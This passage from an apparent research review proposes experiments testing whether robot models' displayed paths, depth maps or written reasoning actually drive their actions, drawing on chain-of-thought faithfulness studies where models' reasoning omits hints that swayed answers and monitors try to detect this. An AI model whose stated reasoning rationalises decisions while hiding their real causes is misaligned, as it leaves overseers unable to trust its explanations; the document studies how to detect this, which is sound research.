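The toy policy shows how training might settle that. Suppose the displayed target is typically off by 2 cm, the bypass is typically off by 1 cm, and the two errors are unrelated. The hand is most accurate when the display has a weight of

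w = 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

which is the weight in the original example. Training the robot only to reach accurately would therefore push it to rely mostly on the bypass, simply because the bypass is better. If sensor supervision reduced the display's typical error to 0.5 cm and left the bypass unchanged, the best weight would rise to 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8. In this case, making the state more accurate would also make it more explanatory.

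In a real robot, though, the two errors are probably related, because the same network computes both from the same camera image. If the errors are identical, every weight gives the same result, so training does not favor the display. A depth sensor that supplies the map while the robot is working would add information that the camera image lacks, so training would favor using the display. A sensor that only provides labels during training gives the finished robot no extra information, because the robot still computes both the map and the action from the camera image.

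## Tests that would separate insight from rationalisation

An accurate state and a matching movement are consistent with either insight or rationalisation, so researchers have to change something and see how the action responds. Suppose a robot must fetch a cup, and two identical cups stand 30 cm apart. The robot displays a path to the left cup and then takes that cup. The table lists five ways to test whether the path explains the movement.

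| Test | What researchers change | What they measure | Result that favours insight | Result that favours rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The robot's path, for an equally sensible path to the right cup | Where the hand goes | To the right cup | Still to the left cup |
| Control edit | The way the path is drawn, but not the route | How much the movement changes | Hardly at all | As much as after a replacement |
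| Closed bypass | The action network's view of the scene, so that only the path shows which cup to take | Which cup the robot takes | The cup at the end of the path | Either cup, at random |
| False cue | The scene, by adding something misleading | Whether the state reveals the robot's mistakes | The state is wrong when the robot is misled | The state looks right while the robot is misled |
| Prediction | What people see before they forecast the robot's action in a changed scene | How often they are right | More often with the state than without it | No more often, or less often |

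### Replacing the path and redrawing it

The replacement should be a path that the robot might have drawn itself. Researchers can run the robot on the same scene until it happens to draw a path to the right cup, and save that path. They then return to a run in which it chose the left cup, restore the image, the instruction and the random seed, and insert the saved path. For a model with a single state, the ideal that Foutter and colleagues describe becomes

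p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

where do(z = z′) means that the researchers set the state to z′ themselves. After the replacement, the robot's actions should be exactly those that the new path calls for, whatever the image shows. A robot with a bypass won't meet this standard, so the useful result is how close it comes.

Replacing the whole path is a better test than deleting part of it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that when researchers cut a language model's reasoning just before the step where its answer seems to settle, the remaining text is often enough for the model to work out the same answer again. A robot that lost the last point of its path could similarly extend the earlier points, so an unchanged movement would not show that the missing point was irrelevant.

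One run per path is also too few, because the robot's choice may vary between runs with the same path. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a sensible design for testing language models. The researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models, collected 100 responses to each of 50 questions under each condition, and compared how often an expected item appeared with and without the hint.

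The control edit rules out effects that have nothing to do with the path's meaning. Manalu and colleagues used a paraphrase as the control in driving models. Researchers can "paraphrase" a path by placing its points elsewhere along the same route, or a depth map by encoding almost the same distances with different codes. If this moves the hand as far as a real replacement does, the action may depend on a hidden code in the path, or the robot may simply be fragile. Manalu and colleagues also reinserted each model's unedited reasoning using the same procedure, to check whether inserting text has an effect by itself. The same check would be easy to run with a path.

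Even a successful replacement doesn't show where the decision originated, because Cox and colleagues found that misleading text could overturn an answer a model had already formed. To learn whether decisions normally pass through the path, researchers have to start with a cause in the scene and trace its effects.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that takes another route. Let o be the original image and o′ the same image with a red sticker beside the right cup. Let z(o) be the path that the robot draws when it sees o, and Y(o, z) the share of runs in which it takes the right cup, given image o and path z. Then

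total effect = Y(o′, z(o′)) − Y(o, z(o))

direct effect = Y(o′, z(o)) − Y(o, z(o))

indirect effect = Y(o, z(o′)) − Y(o, z(o))

The direct effect adds the sticker but keeps the old path. The indirect effect keeps the old image but inserts the path that the robot drew after seeing the sticker. Suppose researchers run all four combinations and find these results:

| Image | Path drawn from | Robot takes the right cup |
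|---|---|---|
| No sticker | Image without sticker | 10% |
| Sticker | Image without sticker | 30% |
| No sticker | Image with sticker | 35% |
| Sticker | Image with sticker | 60% |

The total effect is 60 − 10 = 50 points, the direct effect is 30 − 10 = 20 points, and the indirect effect is 35 − 10 = 25 points. The direct and indirect effects add up to 5 points less than the total because the sticker and the new path have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. With the sticker in view, changing the path adds 60 − 30 = 30 points. The path therefore accounts for 25 to 30 of the 50 points, and a person who watched only the paths would miss the other 20 to 25.

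An indirect effect of zero could mean that the sticker never changed the path, or that it changed the path but the hand didn't follow it. Researchers should therefore report how often the path changed. They should also repeat the analysis with redrawn paths, since an indirect effect could otherwise come from a hidden code in the path.

Zaman and Srivastava used these definitions to study hints that the text doesn't mention. In three small models, the relative size of the two effects depended on the hint. When metadata gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, while black squares marking an option worked mainly through the text. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the text written after the hint made the hinted answer less likely. Measuring only the total effect would not have shown that the direct and indirect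 effects had opposite signs.

Wang and colleagues designed their image-crop test to estimate an indirect effect, so the method already works for visual states. It would need many more runs with a robot, because every combination of image and path has to end in a movement.

### Letting the action see only the state

In principle, researchers could close the bypass in a finished robot by using Shi and colleagues' attention-blocking method to cut every connection to the action network except the one from the displayed path.

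Information about the scene could still get through after the image is hidden, because the network's internal activity for each point of the path already reflects the image. To prevent this, researchers would have to extract the displayed path and have the network read it afresh without the image. Even then, a robot that cannot see the scene will usually fail, as π0.5 did, whatever role its path plays.

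A partial block is more informative. Suppose one cup is red, the other is blue, and the instruction is to fetch the red one. The robot draws its path from the full image and instruction. The action network then receives a version of the image in which both cups are grey, and an instruction that says only "fetch the cup". It still has the visual information it needs to grasp a cup, but only the path shows which one to take. If the robot reliably takes the red cup, the path must have carried the choice. If it takes either cup at random, the path didn't influence which one it took.

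The robot may need some training with grey cups so that they don't confuse it. But this training could also teach it to rely more on its path, as View Dropout did for generated panoramas. A good result would then show that the retrained robot follows its path, but not that the original did.

### Planting a false cue

Researchers usually don't know what caused a robot's choice, but they can test whether a planted cue affected it by running the same scene with and without the cue. If the choice changes, they can then check whether the intermediate state reveals the cue's influence.

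A fair test for geometry needs a geometric cue, such as a realistic, life-size photograph of a cup behind the table. If the robot reaches for the photograph and its depth map shows a solid cup there, the map reveals the mistake. If the robot reaches for it even though the map shows a flat surface, the map looks correct and something else is misleading the robot. A sticker that attracts the robot is a different kind of cue. A path could show that the robot had chosen the cup beside the sticker, but only written reasoning could give the sticker as the reason. Researchers should therefore use both kinds of cue before deciding which state is more revealing.

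They also need to count false alarms. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give a suitable score for written reasoning:

G = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced cases in which the reasoning revealed the influence. Specificity is the share of uninfluenced cases in which the reasoning did not falsely indicate an influence. G is the geometric mean of the two. If a depth map reveals 40% of the robot's mistakes and raises no false alarm in 90% of the other cases, G = √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6.

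Ordinary accuracy can mislead here because many cues rarely change the model's answer. The cues that Hase and Potts reserved for testing changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to one set of exam questions only 16% of the time, so a monitor that always reported "no influence" would be right 84% of the time but have a G of zero.

Hase and Potts raised this monitoring score by 35 points by rewarding models during training for reasoning that helped an AI forecaster predict their answers. The improvement extended to new cues that encouraged an answer, but not to cues that discouraged one. A robot's developers could likewise train it to reveal the cues they planned to test, so the tests should include kinds of cue that the developers have never used.

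### Asking people to forecast the action

If an intermediate state gives people insight into a robot, it should help them predict what the robot will do in a new situation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the basic procedure for testing this in language models. A forecaster sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed version. The forecaster then predicts again after seeing the model's explanation. The gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps.

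For robots, researchers could split people into three groups. Everyone would see a shelf with two jars and learn that the robot took the left one. One group would also see the robot's depth map and path, another would see its written reasoning, and the third would see neither. All three would then see a photograph of the shelf with the jars swapped and predict which jar the robot would take. They must not see its new path or reasoning, because they could then read the answer from either without understanding the robot.

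Written reasoning would probably do better in this example. If the robot wrote that it took the left jar because of its label, people could predict that it would take the right jar once the label moved there. A path to the left jar would not help them predict this. But if an obstacle were moved 5 cm closer to the hand instead, a depth map could help people predict a collision, while a sentence about labels would not. The test should therefore change both the layout and the possible reasons for a choice.

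Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as AI judges. They gave people 50 yes-or-no questions, each with seven follow-up questions, and told them to predict the model's answer, even when they thought that answer was wrong. The model's explanations made both groups' predictions more accurate.

However, explanations written after the answer helped as much as reasoning written before it. The average gain for a weaker AI judge was 0.315 with later explanations and 0.302 with earlier reasoning. For a stronger judge, the gains were 0.156 and 0.149. A forecasting test can therefore show that a state helps predict a robot's behaviour, but researchers need the replacement test to show that the state helped produce it.

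Explanations can also make forecasts worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five AI forecasters of different strengths. Ordinary explanations from two models gave them no advantage. After training, the models' explanations helped the weaker forecasters but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A robot's precise-looking path could mislead an experienced operator in a similar way. Hase and Potts separately count the cases where reasoning helps and where it misleads, and a robot study should do the same.

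The choice of scenes matters as much as the choice of people. Hong and Roth warn that forecasters may repeat the model's first answer, so the robot's choice should change in about half of the new scenes. Hase and Potts selected follow-up questions on which the model and the AI forecaster disagreed about the correct answer. A forecaster that merely assumed the model was right would fail on these questions. Robot studies similarly need scenes in which the robot does something people don't expect.

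### When the edited state contradicts the image

The main objection to replacement tests is that they may class a path as a rationalisation when the robot was right to ignore the replacement. Suppose researchers insert a path that ends at an empty patch of table. The camera shows no cup there, so a good robot should ignore the path. Its hand goes to the cup as before, and the researchers conclude that the path is a rationalisation. But this robot might follow every path that ends at a cup and use the image only when the path makes no sense. Its path would then guide every ordinary movement, and the test would not detect this.

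An unnatural edit can make a state look more important than it is, as well as less. The edited state can disrupt a robot so badly that its actions change a great deal, even if the robot never used the state's content. This was a concern when Tang and colleagues reversed the order of predicted frames.

The objection is strong, but it can't explain every weak effect. If two identical cups are within reach and the robot itself sometimes draws a path to each, the image is consistent with both paths. If the robot ignores the replacement path in this scene, a conflict with the image can't be the reason.

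Researchers can also test this objection, because a robot that weighs its path against the image should rely more on the path when the image gets worse. In the linear reaching example, if blurring the image raised the typical error of the bypass from 1 cm to 4 cm and left the display's at 2 cm, the best weight for the display would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Researchers would have to blur the image after the robot had drawn its path, so that the path stayed accurate. If the path still had no influence when the image was nearly useless, the robot would probably be ignoring the path rather than giving it a low weight.

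There are several ways to avoid the contradiction in the first place:

- **Use ambiguous scenes.** Identical cups work well because the original path and the replacement fit the image equally well.
- **Remove the contradicting evidence.** Suppose a model reads the jars' labels and writes that the left jar contains decaf. Researchers could edit the image so that both labels face the wall, then change "left" to "right" in the text. The new text and the new image are compatible, and only the text shows which jar to take.
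- **Change the image and the state together.** If researchers move a cup in the image and make the same change in the depth map, the robot receives a consistent scene. This shows how far the hand moves when everything agrees, which is a useful upper limit for the effect of changing the map alone.

Image editors are now good enough to make such scenes. Manalu and colleagues asked five people to rate driving images after three programs had removed objects from them. The best program averaged 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.40 and 3.65 for the others. An edited image can still contain small clues, so researchers should also run it with the original state as a control.

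Besides contradiction, an effect may be weak because the model is already nearly certain of its answer, as it was before many of the crops that Wang and colleagues tested. The robot tests should therefore use scenes in which the choice is reasonably open.

It still matters to users if a robot overrides its displayed state, even with good reason. Someone who sees a false depth map will expect an accident that doesn't happen. They may then learn to ignore the map, including when the robot is relying on it.

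### Putting text edits and path edits on one scale

Researchers can't compare the two kinds of state by changing one word of text and one point of a path, because nobody knows whether these are equally large changes. What they can compare is the action that each edit calls for. "Take the right cup" and a path to the right cup both call for the hand to end up 30 cm further right. Let the follow-through be

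F = (m − c) / D

where m is how far the hand's endpoint moves towards the new target after the edit, c is how far it moves after the control edit, and D is the distance between the targets. The result is 1 if the robot fully obeys the new state and 0 if it takes no notice. Suppose the results, averaged over many runs, are:

| Edit | Movement after the edit | Movement after the control | Follow-through |
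|---|---|---|---|
| Path to the right cup | 24 cm | 3 cm | 21 / 30 = 0.7 |
| Text that names the right cup | 13 cm | 1 cm | 12 / 30 = 0.4 |

For the robot in the linear reaching example, the follow-through is 0.2, the same as the weight of its display. Unlike average displacement error, this measure accounts for direction, so a hand that swerves away from the new target doesn't count as following through. Researchers should also report how often the robot took the right cup. An average follow-through of 0.7 might mean it took the right cup in most runs, or that its hand usually stopped somewhere between the two cups.

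The comparison is fair only if both edits are equally clear and natural. To check clarity, researchers could show people either the edited path or the edited text, ask them to mark where the hand should go, and keep only the pairs for which people marked the same place. To check naturalness, they could count how often the robot produces each alternative without editing. If it draws a path to the right cup in 30% of runs but writes "right cup" in only 2%, the text edit is much less natural, and a weaker response to it would mean little.

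Comparing different robots requires one more correction. Manalu and colleagues used blanking the cameras as their yardstick, but that is a much larger change than the edits. A closer comparison would be to change the instruction so that the right cup really is the target, and let the robot draw or write a new state. If its hand then moved 28 cm on average, the 21 cm produced by the path edit would be 75% of the movement that a real change of plan produces.

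### Why one score is not enough

Researchers who study written reasoning have found that measures of faithfulness often disagree. Young reports that Parcalabescu and Frank had already obtained conflicting results by applying several measures to the same data.

Zaman and Srivastava put reasoning that had failed the hint test through two other tests. One replaces the reasoning with three dots, and the other changes the model's parameters to make it "unlearn" individual reasoning steps. Under the unlearning test, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B reasoning texts they could evaluate counted as faithful. A Gemma model of similar size did better than the Llama model on the dots test but worse on the unlearning test, so the two tests would rank the models differently.

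The unlearning test is also lenient, because it counts a whole text as faithful if a single step matters. The hint test depends on a judge to decide whether the text mentions the hint. When Zaman and Srivastava checked their AI judge, its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. Their conclusions held when they repeated the other two tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, but the judge's low scores show the risk of using an AI judge without checking it.

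Improving a model's score on one measure of faithfulness doesn't necessarily improve its scores on others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports on models trained to do better on particular measures. It found that measures that edit the text are related to measures that edit the model's parameters, but gains didn't transfer equally in both directions. It recommends using such measures together, because each captures a different aspect of faithfulness.

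Tests of robots should also report follow-through and forecasting separately. A path might have high follow-through but be no help in forecasting, because it controls the hand without revealing why the robot chose a particular cup. Averaging the two results would hide this difference, which is the most useful finding. Researchers should decide before the experiment which combination of results would count as insight.

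### A matched comparison of text and geometry

Most existing results can't show whether geometry is more faithful than text, because the models being compared also differ in size, training data and how much image information reaches the action network without passing through the text or geometry. The decisive experiment would train three versions of one base model on the same robot recordings: one that writes text before acting, one that produces geometric states, and one that does neither. The rest of the training would be identical, and the action network would have the same access to the image in each version.

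If the training labels include reasons in the text version and exact distances in the geometric version, the two versions differ in content as well as in medium. Researchers could first give both the same content, such as which cup to take and on which side to pass the bowl. They could then repeat the experiment with richer text and geometry, closer to what developers would use. If the geometric version had a higher follow-through in both experiments, that would be good evidence that models rely more on geometry. If the difference appeared only in the second, it would probably come from the extra detail.

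Each version would need several training runs, since two robots trained in the same way can still turn out differently. Smaller differences between the robots also take more test scenes to detect. If one robot follows edited paths in 60% of scenes and the other follows edited text in 40%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 95 independent scenes per robot. If the rates are 55% and 45%, it requires about 390 scenes per robot.

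No published study appears to have run this comparison, although several have done part of it. *Thinking in Text and Images* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of one robot model on the same data. Intermediate states improved success on the long LIBERO tasks from 37.7% to 62.0% with text, 68.4% with predicted images and 92.4% with both.

The researchers then hid 30% of the text or 30% of the images, only in the version that used both. Average success across the four LIBERO suites fell from 95.5% to 92.2% without some of the text and to 90.0% without some of the images. The two changes may not be equally severe, and hiding part of a plan doesn't test whether the robot would follow a different one. The robot had also learned during training to cope with missing and noisy states.

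*Unifying Perception and Action* (2025) also compares text and visual reasoning on one base model. The success rate on LIBERO was 53.7% without reasoning, 56.2% with text reasoning and 68.9% with visual reasoning, but the comparison doesn't include edits to either kind of reasoning.

Gao and colleagues varied the form of the reasoning instead of the medium. Their robot normally learns reasoning tied to the visual cues it selects. When they trained it on free-form explanations instead, a score for how well the reasoning matched those cues fell from 0.929 to 0.052, and success fell from 90.5% to 82.4%. The low matching score is unsurprising because the free-form version never learned to name the cues. Still, the results suggest that how developers label the reasoning can matter a great deal, so a comparison of media should use the same kind of labels throughout.

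*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. Its models solve visual puzzles, such as mazes and block rotations, by alternating between text and pictures. One model, SenseNova-U1, scored 0.638 out of 1 when trained with full text and several pictures, 0.629 when trained with meaningless placeholders instead of the text, and 0.527 when trained with a single picture instead of several. The corresponding scores for a second model, ThinkMorph, were 0.373, 0.374 and 0.349.

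They then edited the intermediate states of the fully trained SenseNova-U1 while it worked:

| Edit | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.638 |
| Text removed | 0.533 |
| Text contradicted, for example "left" changed to "right" | 0.530 |
| Picture removed | 0.099 |
| Picture covered with strong noise | 0.190 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the pictures matter more than the text, and the gap is large. False text did no more harm than missing text, so the model showed little sign of following the false text. But the pictures were altered more severely. Strong noise destroys most of what a picture shows, while changing "left" to "right" leaves a normal sentence. The final answer is also a picture, so the model may need the previous picture to draw it, whether or not it uses that picture to plan. A matched test would replace the picture with an equally clear one showing a different move, and the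 text with a sentence describing that same new move. In a robot, researchers could then measure how closely the hand followed each.
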